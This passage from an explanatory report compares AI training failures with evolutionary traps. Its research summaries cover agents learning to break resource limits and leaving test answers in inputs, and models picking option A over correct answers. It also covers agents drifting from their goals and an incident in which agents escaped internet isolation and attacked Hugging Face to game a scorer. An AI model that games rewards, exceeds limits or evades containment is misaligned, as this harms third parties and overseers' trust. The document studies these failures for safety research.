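In CoinRun, by contrast, even a few levels with the coin elsewhere helped, because they rewarded the behaviour the designers wanted. Shen's rare tasks reward unwanted behaviour, so more training makes the problem worse.

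Shen trained one model for each condition, so other seeds might give different rates. How often such conflicts occur in real training data is also unknown. Shen suspects that developers can't avoid them entirely at scale, but introduced them deliberately in these experiments.

### How large a penalty has to be

The penalty in Shen's experiments is a fixed amount, λ, which the agent loses if it breaks any limit during the episode. Let V_c be the reward of the best permitted solution and V_s the reward of the best forbidden one. The permitted solution becomes the better choice when

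λ > V_s − V_c

Suppose the best permitted solution earns 0.7 and the best forbidden one earns 1.0. A penalty of 0.2 leaves the forbidden solution with 0.8, which is still more than the permitted one earns. A penalty of 0.4 leaves it with 0.6, so the agent does better by keeping to the limit. Shen used a penalty of 1, which would reduce the forbidden solution's reward to 0.

This calculation assumes that the check catches every violation, which is possible in Shen's environments because they record each action. If a check caught only one violation in five, a penalty of 1 would reduce the agent's reward by only 0.2 per violation on average, which is too little to deter it in this example. Raising the penalty to 2 would make the average large enough, but it would also give the agent a stronger incentive to avoid detection.

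A fixed penalty also doesn't discourage an agent that has already broken one limit from breaking others, because the penalty stays the same. A penalty that grew with each violation would discourage this, though Shen didn't test one.

Even a large enough penalty only changes which policy is best, and training may not find that policy. In the table, the model trained with the penalty still broke a limit in 8.3% of attempts. The result was much worse when Shen applied the penalty to a model that had already learned to break limits. After further training with task reward alone, that model broke a limit in 44 of 48 attempts at the computing task. After further training with the penalty instead, it still did so in 34. The tests and the amount of training differed from those in the table, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that preventing a model from learning to break limits is easier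 than training it to stop.

### What carried over to new tasks

The model trained on task reward kept breaking limits on new tasks of the same kind. Shen tested the models on 24 new computing tasks with different allowances and two ways of wording the rule. In the 288 attempts where the limit mattered, the starting model made 10 profitable violations, the model trained on task reward made 135, and the model trained with the penalty made one. The pattern was similar when Shen replaced the overall allowance with a separate one for each account, a rule absent from training.

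The penalty also helped agents respect requirements for publishing work, although they had trained only on resource limits. In 32 new tasks, the agent had to complete work and publish it with a valid report and approval. After the report passed, the owner changed the rule for checking the work, so the agent needed a new report even though the work was correct. A later review changed what the approval had to cover.

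| | Starting model | Task reward only | Task reward and penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changing rules for reports and approval | 67.2% | 53.1% | 89.1% |
| The same, with permissions that also changed | 42.2% | 45.3% | 56.3% |

The figures are the share of attempts in which the agent completed the task without breaking any limit. Part of the increase from 53.1% to 89.1% reverses the damage done by training on task reward alone, and the improvement over the starting model is about 22 percentage points. In the harder version, the owner withdrew permission to use an outside service and later restored it for some data only. The penalty helped less there, and the agent still broke a limit in more than 40% of attempts.

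All the models finished all the work in both versions, so checking the result would have revealed no difference between them. Shen's check uses the full history because looking only at the final state would miss some violations. For example, an agent can publish with an outdated report and obtain a valid one afterwards, which leaves everything looking correct.

Shen found shortcuts outside these tasks too. In one benchmark, agents build a program that makes predictions from data. The agent trained on task reward left the test answers among the program's inputs, although it was not allowed to use them. The program's predictions were almost perfect, but it failed when Shen hid the answers. Shen documents two cases of this kind but doesn't estimate how common they are.

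The shortcuts in these examples are all similar, but learning to cheat on tasks might also change a model's behaviour in other areas, which would be more worrying. Shen cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which reward hacking generalised to broader misalignment. Shen's own experiments don't test this, and they use a small model and deliberately simple tasks. Stronger models may begin with fewer violations, but nobody has tested whether training on task reward would increase violations more or less than in a small one.

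### When the correct answer is always A

Shen's reward favoured breaking the limits. A reward can also be correct on every training example and still leave a language model with the wrong rule, as it did for the agent in CoinRun. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* gives a simple example, using school maths problems turned into multiple-choice questions with four options. The correct answer was always option A in one version of the training data and in a random position in the other. The 1,266 questions were otherwise identical.

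The researchers trained ten models from three families (Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3) with GRPO, using up to three seeds each. They then tested them on 135 new questions with the correct answers in random positions. After training with random positions, Qwen2.5 1.5B got about 67% right and chose A 33% of the time. After training with the correct answer always at A, it chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, which is close to chance.

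Larger Qwen models mostly kept answering correctly, but size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. The difference may depend on how much reward a model could gain from the shortcut, though the experiment did not test this. A model that already gets 67% of the questions right can earn reward on another 33% by always choosing A, while one that gets 95% right can gain only 5%.

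Many of the models could still do the maths. In one example, Qwen2.5 3B had to work out how much more one juice box cost than another. It correctly calculated $2, which was option D, and then answered A. The next table shows how often GPT-4.1-mini judged that a model's reasoning supported the correct answer but its choice was wrong. "Retrained" refers to the model trained with the answer always at A and then for 200 more steps with the answer in random positions.

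| Model | Random positions | Always A | Retrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11% | 43% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6% | 66% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3% | 5% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 29% | 11% |

A stricter test, which checked for the correct number at the end of the reasoning, gave lower figures, such as 19% instead of 66% for Qwen2.5 3B. Both tests showed a large increase for that model.

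In the models that could still do the maths, this was goal misgeneralisation rather than a lost skill. The training procedure may have made the shortcut easier to learn, because the first stage asked for a letter with no reasoning. The reward also never required the reasoning and the answer to agree.

The habit of choosing A spread to other subjects in some models. On 50 questions in subjects such as biology and management, Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A 72–80% of the time, compared with 24–32% after training with random positions. The researchers also asked it to choose between earning money by killing people and through honest work. It chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when that was option A and never when it was option B. The model had learned to prefer option A, not violence, but someone who asked the question in only one order could easily have thought it preferred violence.

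Retraining with random positions removed the habit unevenly. Two of the three Qwen2.5 1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the questions from other subjects. Qwen2.5 1.5B still chose the killing option 70% of the time when that option came first. A developer who checked only whether accuracy had recovered on the maths questions could miss this.

### Running for longer than in training

An agent can face a new situation even when the questions stay the same. As it works, the record of its earlier actions and their results becomes part of its input. After enough steps, that record may be unlike anything in training, even if each new step is ordinary. The agent's behaviour can therefore change while its parameters stay fixed.

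*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) separates three things that can make a task "long": the number of steps it needs, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and whether the system keeps information for later. An agent can do a long task with a short input by summarising its earlier work, but the summary may leave out something important, such as a limit that somebody stated at the beginning.

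Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift, the tendency of an agent to move away from the goal in its instructions. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund, with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agents received news and messages that favoured the other goal, such as emails from unhappy investors, but none contained a direct instruction to change goals.

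The researchers compared each agent's investments with those it made without pressure. If it put 80% of its available money into suitable stocks without pressure and 60% with it, its drift score was 0.2. When simply told their goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was low emissions. Telling them to pursue only that goal and ignore the other reduced the drift considerably. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then stayed almost perfectly on task for more than 100,000 tokens.

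In a second test, the agents first had to pursue the other goal as a temporary step and then return to the main one. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more they drifted afterwards. Arike and colleagues found evidence that the agents were increasingly copying the pattern of their earlier actions. The agent in Keys and Chests similarly kept collecting keys when they were no longer useful, but it had learned that habit in training, whereas these agents picked theirs up during the task.

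Newer models did much better on the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found no drift over 30 steps apart from minor fluctuations. They used more explicit instructions than Arike's team and a different drift score, so the results aren't directly comparable. But the older GPT-4o mini still drifted in the new test, which suggests that the models had improved.

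That improvement was fragile. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 steps, until it had drifted, and then gave its record to another model to continue, still with instructions to maximise profits. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift and made it worse. Models that reasoned before acting resisted the drift better, but some recognised the correct goal without fully pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments.

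Some of this drift may come from misunderstood instructions. In the test with a temporary goal, many models spent new money on profitable stocks but didn't sell the low-emission stocks they already had. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions required the agents to use the whole budget, including existing stocks. In another test, GPT-5-mini stayed on task when the instructions included that requirement but drifted when they didn't.

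An agent's record of its own earlier actions can also lead it to pursue the wrong goal. Menon and colleagues let each model maximise profits for 15 steps, then rewrote the original instructions to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one, though the version of Claude that reasoned first usually switched.

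A simple test of obedience didn't predict which models would drift. When a user's message directly contradicted the main instructions, the Gemini models usually followed the user, although they had resisted the indirect pressure well. Menon and colleagues also tested the agents in a simulated emergency room, where they had to rank patients by a rule. The effect of another agent's record differed considerably between the two settings, so good behaviour in one long task is weak evidence of good behaviour in another.

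These experiments show that a long record can act as a distribution shift. They don't show whether a short training horizon makes an agent more likely to drift, because the researchers used finished models and didn't vary how they were trained. Researchers could test this by training some copies of one model on short episodes and others on long ones, then giving them all the same record to continue.

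Longer episodes would make it harder to tell from the reward which actions were good, for example if an agent takes 200 actions and gets a single pass or fail at the end. Chen and colleagues reviewed 1,547 papers on long tasks and found that researchers increasingly add scores for individual steps. These scores are more informative, but each is another proxy that the agent could optimize instead of the task. Chen and colleagues also warn that the step scores used in training and testing may rest on the same mistaken idea of progress. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, when user approval influenced both the training and the A/B test.

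### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, more than to steal answers. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI reported that similar behaviour had earned reward in training, and that attempts to probe and exploit the environment became more common during one of the training runs behind the main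 model. This suggests that the reward failed to penalise forbidden methods, as in Shen's experiments. The message board was also unlike the agents' usual training conditions, so a distribution shift probably contributed. Neither report links the attack to a short training horizon, and METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI did find that agents were more likely to join the message board when it let them work for longer, but the length of a run is different from how far ahead training had credited rewards.

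## How do evolved behaviours fail when an environment changes?

Animals also have behaviours that worked in the past but do harm under new conditions. Natural selection produced these behaviours, and writers on AI often compare it with training. People tend to describe natural selection wrongly, as if evolution or the animals themselves were aiming at reproduction.

### Selection without foresight

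Suppose 1% of a population carries a gene variant that leaves 2% more copies per generation than the alternative. The ratio of the variant to the alternative grows by a factor of 1.02 each generation, so the variant reaches half the population after about 232 generations and 99% after about 464. If conditions then change and the variant becomes harmful, that harm could not have slowed its earlier spread, because the spread depended only on how many copies the variant left before the change.

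Selection acts against harmful behaviour even when the harm comes late. A variant that makes a parent lay eggs where the eggs will die becomes rarer, even if the parent is dead by then. But selection can't respond to conditions that have not occurred yet.

Tooby and Cosmides (1990) conclude in *The Past Explains the Present* that present conditions can't explain how an organism is designed. An organism gets its genes at conception and then "blindly executes the programs it inherits". These programs can respond flexibly to present conditions, but past conditions determined how they respond. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), they call organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers", where fitness means success in passing on genes.

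Some of these programs do pursue goals. A hungry animal, for example, may search until it finds food and then stop. But its goal is food, and it doesn't need to know that eating helps it reproduce. Tooby and Cosmides think people often confuse the process that shaped an animal with the animal's own goals.

One human example comes from Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children grew up together in small mixed groups from infancy. As adults, they tended to have no sexual interest in each other. The proposed explanation is an inherited mechanism that reduces sexual interest in anyone a person lived with closely in early childhood. For most of human history those people were usually siblings, so the mechanism prevented inbreeding. In the kibbutzim, it instead reduced interest in suitable partners.

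Other biologists objected to this way of explaining behaviour. Austin Hughes argued in 1987 that a widespread behaviour should be explained by what it contributes to fitness now. Tooby and Cosmides reply that a researcher can always invent some present benefit, such as strangers being easier to deceive than childhood companions. But researchers can also invent stories about the past, and Symons (1990) points out in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that calling a trait an adaptation is itself a claim about past environments. Tooby and Cosmides therefore require evidence that the trait fits a recurring ancestral problem so closely that chance is an unlikely explanation.

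### Mayflies on asphalt

In an evolutionary trap, an animal follows a cue that used to lead to a good outcome but now leads to a bad one, usually because people have suddenly changed the environment. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) uses the narrower term "ecological trap" for cases where the animal chooses a bad habitat. According to Robertson and Blumstein (2019), animals in the most severe traps prefer the option with the worst result.

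Mayflies are one of the better-tested examples. The adults live only briefly, mate in swarms and lay their eggs on water. A single female carries 6,000 to 9,000 eggs. Near a mountain creek in Hungary, mayflies also laid their eggs on a dry asphalt road, where the eggs died.

Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, suspected that the cue was polarised light. Light reflected from a smooth horizontal surface, such as calm water, vibrates mostly horizontally, and many water insects can detect this. The researchers laid different sheets on the road and counted the mayflies that landed on a 10 cm square of each. The table gives the totals for one species from 24 thirty-second counts on one evening. Brightness is relative to the aluminium foil.

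| Surface | Brightness | Degree of polarisation | Landings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shiny black plastic | 23% | 55% | 651 |
| Matt black cloth | 24% | 9% | 29 |
| Shiny aluminium foil | 100% | 3% | 12 |
| Matt white cloth | 100% | 3% | 2 |

The plastic and the black cloth were about equally dark, and all the sheets were at the same temperature, so neither darkness nor warmth can explain the difference. When the researchers held the plastic vertically, the mayflies stopped swarming around it. When they caught mayflies over the plastic and released them on another surface, the insects returned to the plastic. After the evening's swarming, the mayflies rested on all the sheets alike, so the preference was specific to reproduction.

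Light reflected from dry asphalt was about 31% polarised, and smooth, dark patches of asphalt attracted more mayflies than rough, light ones. Asphalt can be a stronger cue than the creek, because ripples scatter the reflected light and light coming up from under the water partly cancels its horizontal polarisation. Biologists call an artificial cue that is stronger than the natural one a supernormal stimulus.

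Some water insects that land on an unsuitable surface soon leave it. Kriska and his co-authors never saw the mayflies do this, and suggest that the visual cue may have overridden the insects' other senses. An animal that checked a second cue, such as the feel of water, would be harder to trap. Dragonflies can assess several features of a pond, but according to *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies* (2026), it is still unclear how important these features are relative to polarisation.

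The experiments establish what attracts the mayflies, and the eggs laid on the road are certainly lost. The experiments don't show how much the road reduced the mayfly population, which would require comparing the number of eggs lost there with the number laid in the creek.

A study of nematomorphs supports the idea that polarisation used to be a good guide to water. These parasitic worms grow inside mantids and make them jump into water, where the worms live as adults. *A potential evolutionary trap for the extended phenotype of a nematomorph parasite* (2024) reports that strongly polarised reflections reliably indicated permanent water, in which the worms would not dry out. Infected mantids preferred such reflections, but they also walked on asphalt roads more often than on cement ones, so the same cue can mislead an animal that a parasite is steering.

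### Beetles on beer bottles

*Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) reports that male jewel beetles in Western Australia tried to mate with discarded beer bottles. The researchers put four more bottles on open ground. Within 30 minutes, two of them had attracted beetles, and six males in all mounted the bottles. KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) says the males stayed until the researchers removed them. One held on while ants bit his genitals. *Beetles on bottle* (2011), a first-hand account, describes ants pulling beetles to the ground and dismembering them.

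The bottles were brown, with rows of small bumps near the base that reflected light much as a female's wing cases do. Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the colour and reflections together attracted the males. A wine bottle of a different brown attracted none, according to Scientific American's *IgNobel prize winner*. But the experiment was small and did not vary colour and bumps separately, so the cue is less certain than in the mayfly case. Mitchell (2016) later described the beetles pursuing fluorescent orange safety equipment, which suggests that colour alone may sometimes be enough.

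Males wasted mating time on the bottles and some died, but Mitchell reports that the attraction was not considered a threat to the species. A behaviour can fail badly for individuals without endangering the population, especially if most members never encounter the new object.

### When a trap lasts

Robertson, Rehage and Sih (2013), in *Ecological novelty and the emergence of evolutionary traps*, review many such cases, including albatrosses that die from eating floating rubbish that looks like food. *Color polarization vision mediates the strength of an evolutionary trap* (2018) argues that a trap that kills animals or their young should create strong selection against the behaviour, so one might expect it to disappear quickly. The paper cites urban moths that have evolved a weaker attraction to artificial light.

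But selection needs inherited differences and enough time. Suppose a population has 1,000 female insects. Those that lay eggs on asphalt leave an average of 0.6 daughters that survive to breed, those that avoid it leave 1.5, and daughters inherit their mother's behaviour. If 5% of the females avoid asphalt at the start, the population falls to about 374 after three generations and then recovers. If only 0.5% avoid it, the population falls to about 103 after six generations before it recovers.

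Whether the second population survives depends on how small it can safely get. If it needs at least 200 females, for example to find mates, it will die out even though the better behaviour was spreading. Schlaepfer and his co-authors warn that a trap can cause extinction if numbers fall below a critical level before the population has adapted. The 2018 paper adds that a trap may persist, even while a population collapses, if the behaviour develops in much the same way in every individual. Selection then has few alternatives to favour.

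*How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* (2012) found in a mathematical model that extinction was more likely when people degraded a habitat the animals already used than when people added a new, bad one. A plausible reason is that adding a bad habitat leaves the good one in place for animals that still choose it. In the model, rapid evolution also had considerable potential to save a population.

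Learning can be faster than selection because it works within one lifetime. *Introduced species as evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Sherman and colleagues, 2005) discusses both as ways for native animals to adjust to invasive species. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) notes that animals often first respond to something new with whatever used to work. To learn a better response, an animal has to survive the mistake and experience its result. A bird can learn this way after eating an unpleasant new insect, but a mayfly dies before her eggs would have hatched, so she can't learn from their failure.

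People can also remove the trap. Lamps on bridges draw water insects up from the river, and the insects then lay their eggs on the road. The 2018 paper describes LEDs at the water surface that can attract the insects to lay their eggs on the river instead.

### Human diet and contraception

The evidence that overeating and contraception are human versions of the beer bottle case is much less direct than the evidence about mayflies, though popular accounts often treat them that way.

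Milk digestion in adults is a well-established case of selection adapting people to a changed environment. Most mammals stop producing lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar, after weaning, but many adults in peoples with a long history of herding still produce it. Tooby and Cosmides list this among the few exceptions to their view that human adaptations date from before agriculture.

The usual explanation for why people like sweet and fatty food is that calories were scarce for their ancestors. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* supports the general idea by arguing that if taste maximised fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would start to enjoy lettuce and dislike cheeseburgers. This is a good argument against perfect maximisation, since plenty of people overeat and still like cheeseburgers. But it doesn't show that past scarcity produced the preference,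 or how much the preference contributes to obesity compared with prices, advertising and less physical work. Poor health also doesn't always mean low fitness, because a disease that develops after people have had their children can do them great harm but hardly change how many descendants they leave.

Contraception lets people have sex without conceiving, and many people who could raise more children choose not to. This is evidence against the idea that humans try to have as many descendants as possible. It is plausible that sexual desire spread because sex usually led to children, and that contraception broke this link. But that is a conjecture about the past, and it explains only part of what people do now. Birth rates in France fell throughout the nineteenth century, long before the contraceptive pill, and people also want children for their own sake and weigh the costs of raising them.

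Using contraception is not a mistake in the way that laying eggs on asphalt is, because people who use it generally know what it does, and having fewer descendants need not make anyone's life worse. If inherited differences affect how many children people have under modern conditions, selection could eventually change human preferences, but nobody can infer the direction from today's birth rates alone.

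### Selection inside one patient

Selection can also cause harm without any change in the outside world. A microbe has to multiply inside one host and then spread to another. Within a host, the variants that multiply fastest become common, even if they are bad at spreading to other hosts. Levin and Bull (1994) proposed in *Short-sighted evolution and the virulence of pathogenic microorganisms* that the virulence of some microbes, meaning the harm they do to their host, is an accidental result of this selection.

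Levin and Bull suggest bacterial meningitis, polio and AIDS as candidates. The bacteria that cause meningitis usually live harmlessly in the nose and throat and spread from there to other people. A variant that invades the fluid around the brain can multiply there, but it has no good route to the next person and may kill the patient. It can leave many descendants for a few days and none after that. The harmless population can keep producing similar variants in new patients, so the disease recurs even though selection between patients never favours it.

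This process can go further in a longer infection. Suppose a variant starts as one virus in 1,000, its ratio to the ordinary strain grows by 20% each day, and it is half as likely to infect somebody else. It makes up 0.6% of the viruses in the patient after 10 days, about half after 38 days, and 98% after 60 days. A virus therefore passes on mostly the ordinary strain if it usually spreads in the first 10 days, but mostly the variant if it usually spreads after two months.

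Severe disease alone isn't evidence for short-sighted evolution. *The germ theory revisited* (2024) explains that virulence can also help a microbe spread, so selection between hosts often favours an intermediate level. *The evolution and maintenance of virulence in microparasites* (1996) proposes distinguishing the two explanations by taking microbes from the damaged tissue and competing them there against the strain that started the infection. If evolution was short-sighted, the later microbes should grow better in that tissue but should not be unusually common at the site from which the infection spreads to other hosts.

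The results so far are mixed. Lythgoe, Pellis and Fraser (2013) modelled the problem in *Is HIV short-sighted?* and found that the outcome depends on which mutations help the virus inside a patient. In a 2025 experiment, *Complex interactions in the life cycle of a simple parasite*, selecting a parasite for late transmission made it more virulent than selecting it for early transmission. This was the opposite of what a theoretical model had predicted and an earlier experiment with a moth virus had found.

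Short-sighted evolution can even make a microbe less harmful. *The microbiota conditions a gut milieu that selects for wild-type Salmonella Typhimurium* (2023) reports that weakened *Salmonella* mutants took over in mice that had lost most of their gut bacteria to antibiotics. But in mice with a complex community of gut bacteria, *Salmonella* has to cause severe inflammation to stay in the gut for long, so the mutants' advantage depended on the loss of those bacteria.

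## What does natural selection tell us about trained AI systems?

Some writers on AI safety treat human evolution as a warning. Natural selection favoured traits that led to more descendants, yet it produced people who mostly pursue other things. Training an AI system for a goal might likewise produce a system that pursues something else.

### The argument from evolution

Hubinger and colleagues gave an influential version in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They distinguish the base objective, the criterion by which training selects a system, from the mesa-objective, the goal that the trained system itself pursues if it pursues one. Humans are their example of how the two can differ. The argument runs as follows:

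1. Natural selection made human traits more common if they led to more surviving copies of the genes behind them.
2. The resulting minds pursue food, sex, friendship, status and much else, but hardly anybody tries to maximise copies of their genes.
3. Training also strengthens behaviour according to an outside criterion, and it may also produce a system that pursues goals.
4. So training a system on a criterion need not produce a system that pursues that criterion.

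Yudkowsky and Soares draw a much stronger conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". They think today's training methods would give a very capable AI system goals its developers never intended, and that this would be fatal for humanity.

The fourth step is only that a system does not always pursue what it was trained on, so one counterexample is enough to support it. The stronger conclusion also requires that AI training is likely to produce a gap between what a system pursues and what it was trained on, and that this gap would be large. Whether evolution supports either claim depends on how closely natural selection resembles AI training.

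A gap between what a system was selected for and what it pursues isn't always bad. Someone who arranged their whole life around copying their genes would have no such gap, but would be alarming to be around. An AI system that pursued its own reward would have no gap either, but it might seize control of the sensor that determines the reward. Designers care whether the policy pursues the goal they intended, which may also differ from the reward.

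### How the two processes differ

| | Natural selection | Reinforcement learning with a neural network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What varies | Genes, through mutation and recombination, whether or not the change helps | Actions, which the policy samples. Each update then moves the parameters in a calculated direction |
| What carries the signal | The number of surviving descendants | A reward for each action or episode |
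| How often feedback comes | Once a generation | After each batch of episodes, hundreds or thousands of times in a run |
| How far ahead credit reaches | Over as many generations as the lineage lasts | To the end of the episode, or less far if γ is below 1 |
| Can anyone inspect and retrain? | No | Developers can test the policy, partly inspect it and retrain it |
| Does the criterion stay fixed? | The traits that leave more descendants change with the environment | The reward rule stays the same until developers change it |
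| What is inherited | Genes, but little of what a parent learned, except through culture | The parameters, with everything training has put into them |

Natural selection doesn't generally have a short horizon. Suppose a population has one male for every four females. Every child has one father and one mother, so the average male has four times as many children as the average female. A mother who has only sons has no more children than a mother who has only daughters, but she can expect four times as many grandchildren. Genes that lead to more sons therefore spread until males are no longer scarce. So the mayflies on asphalt and the beetles on beer bottles are examples of failure after the environment changed, but they are weak evidence about short training horizons. Selection inside a single patient, as with meningitis bacteria, is a closer match for short-horizon training.

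Optimists' main argument is that developers can test and retrain their systems. This is an advantage, but only for failures that somebody notices. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but its tests had missed the problem.

### What happens to equally good types

Replicator dynamics, the standard model of selection in a very large population, gives the rate at which the share xᵢ of type i changes:

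xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here fᵢ is the type's fitness and f̄ is the population average. Two types with the same fitness grow or shrink by the same proportion, so the ratio between them stays constant.

The policy gradient in the Alice and Bob analysis changes a behaviour's logit, rather than its share, at the rate wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where wᵢ is the behaviour's share, rᵢ is its reward and r̄ is the average reward.

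Suppose A, B and C have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and earn rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.9. Under replicator dynamics, A's share initially grows at a rate of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and B's at 0.03, while C's shrinks at 0.09. Under the policy gradient, these same numbers are the growth rates of the logits. A behaviour gains share only if its logit grows faster than the weighted average of all three rates, which is

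0.6 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.03 − 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.036

B's logit grows at only 0.03, so B loses share from the very start, even though it earns the highest possible reward.

| Share of C remaining | A and B, replicator dynamics | A and B, policy gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (start) | 60% and 30% | 60% and 30% |
| 5% | 63% and 32% | 67% and 28% |
| 1% | 66% and 33% | 79% and 20% |
| 0.1% | 67% and 33% | 91% and 9% |

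If the environment later changes in B's favour, a population under selection would still have plenty of B, while the trained policy might hardly use it.

The policy gradient is also slow to make a rare behaviour common again. Suppose there are only two behaviours, and the one with a share of 0.1% becomes the only one rewarded. Its share reaches one half after about 7 units of time under replicator dynamics, but takes about 500 under the policy gradient with the same step size, because the factor wᵢ makes the behaviour's logit grow very slowly while the behaviour is rare. Hennes and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, removed this factor with a one-line change to the algorithm. Their version adapted faster than the ordinary policy gradient when conditions changed, and did better in small poker games.

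The contrast is less sharp outside these idealised models. In a finite population, the shares of equally fit types drift by chance until one takes over. Once C has gone, B has a one in three chance of taking over. Many developers also penalise a language model for moving away from its starting point. Under the usual KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded behaviours by the same factor, so it keeps A and B in their original ratio, as idealised selection would. One kind of training therefore tends to lose B, but training in general doesn't have to.

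### Average reward and long-run growth

Selection and training can also favor different types. Suppose each plant of a risky type leaves 3 descendants in a wet year and 0.3 in a dry one, while each plant of a steady type leaves 1.2 every year. If wet and dry years are equally common, the risky type averages more descendants per plant each year, 1.65 against 1.2. But after one wet year and one dry year, the risky type has 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 times as many plants as it started with, while the steady type has 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times as many.

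If each type starts with 100 plants, about 35 risky plants and 3,800 steady ones remain after ten wet and ten dry years, in any order. The type with the higher geometric mean wins in the long run, and that mean is about 0.95 for the risky type and 1.2 for the steady one. Biologists use this to explain bet-hedging, in which organisms give up some average success to avoid disaster. Some desert plants, for example, produce seeds that don't all germinate in the same year.

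Now suppose that a training episode lasts one year and the reward is the factor by which the plants multiply. Training on average reward favours the risky policy, because a bad episode lowers the average but doesn't leave fewer copies of the policy for the next episode. The risky option has the higher average whenever p, the chance of a wet year, is above 1/3, but it grows faster in the long run only when p is above about 0.60. Between those values, average-reward training favours the risky type and selection doesn't.

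A longer horizon doesn't fix this. If an episode lasted 20 years and the reward were the final number of plants per starting plant, the expected reward at p = 0.5 would be about 22,000 for the risky policy and 38 for the steady one. The risky policy's high average comes from a few histories with unusually many wet years, and it would finish ahead in only about 13% of histories. If an AI system manages someone's savings for 20 years, the typical outcome may matter more to that person than the average.

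Designers can correct this by rewarding the logarithm of the multiplier. The risky policy then averages (1.10 − 1.20)/2 = −0.05 a year, and the steady one averages 0.18. Natural selection favours the steady type without this correction, but only because a dry year affects every plant of the risky type at once. If each plant's luck were independent, a large risky population would grow by a factor of about 1.65 every year, and selection would favour the risky type instead.

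### Did the human case have special causes?

The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly improve across many areas and its safety training stops working. People who expect it often point to how quickly human abilities outgrew anything that natural selection had directly produced. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that this rapid growth had causes that are missing from AI development.

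Pope explains the human jump by comparing the speeds of two kinds of learning. Even at a conservative two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while selection takes one step per generation. In most species, everything an animal has learned dies with it, but human culture passes on some of what people learn. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would accumulate knowledge about 100,000 times faster than genes do.

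AI developers have no comparable body of wasted learning that they could start to use. To recreate that situation, Pope says, they would have to build a system that contains its own learner, leave human values out of that learner's objective, give it about a billion times more optimisation than the outer training process, and let it run unsupervised. Experiments with two-level training have used far smaller ratios. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop than in its outer loop, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner loop.

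Pope makes a different argument about goals. People learn throughout their lives, so someone who grows up in a city has had different training from a distant ancestor who grew up on the savannah. If the two behave differently, that is not an example of one trained policy failing in a new environment.

Brains do learn during an animal's life, but selection acted on genes, which have changed little since then. Genes influence what a brain finds rewarding, such as sweet food, and that influence can have different effects once sugar is cheap. The genes are therefore a single product of selection whose environment later changed. AI systems can also keep learning after training, as when an agent copies the pattern in the record of its own earlier actions, so a second level of learning isn't unique to animals.

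Pope's explanation therefore weakens the prediction of a sudden jump in ability more than it weakens the point about goals. Pope names two other ways that progress could still be rapid: AI systems that do AI research and AI systems that keep refining their own training data. The second seems riskier to Pope because feedback loops could gradually move a system away from human values. But Pope expects both to be less abrupt than the human jump and easier to study, since researchers can run experiments on them beforehand.

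### What did selection select for?

Critics also dispute the first premise. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and is not a separate target of selection. When soot darkened English trees, dark peppered moths survived better because birds found them harder to see. When the air became cleaner, pale moths did better again. Selection can be described as favouring fitness both times, even though the colour it favoured changed.

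*The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, compares natural selection to a farmer breeding cows. The cows that the farmer allows to breed are by definition the fit ones, but it would be odd to say that the farmer breeds for fitness when the aim is milk. By the same standard, selection favoured humans who ate, mated, found allies and avoided disease. People still want to do these things, so the gap between what selection favoured and what people pursue looks much smaller than it does when fitness is treated as the target.

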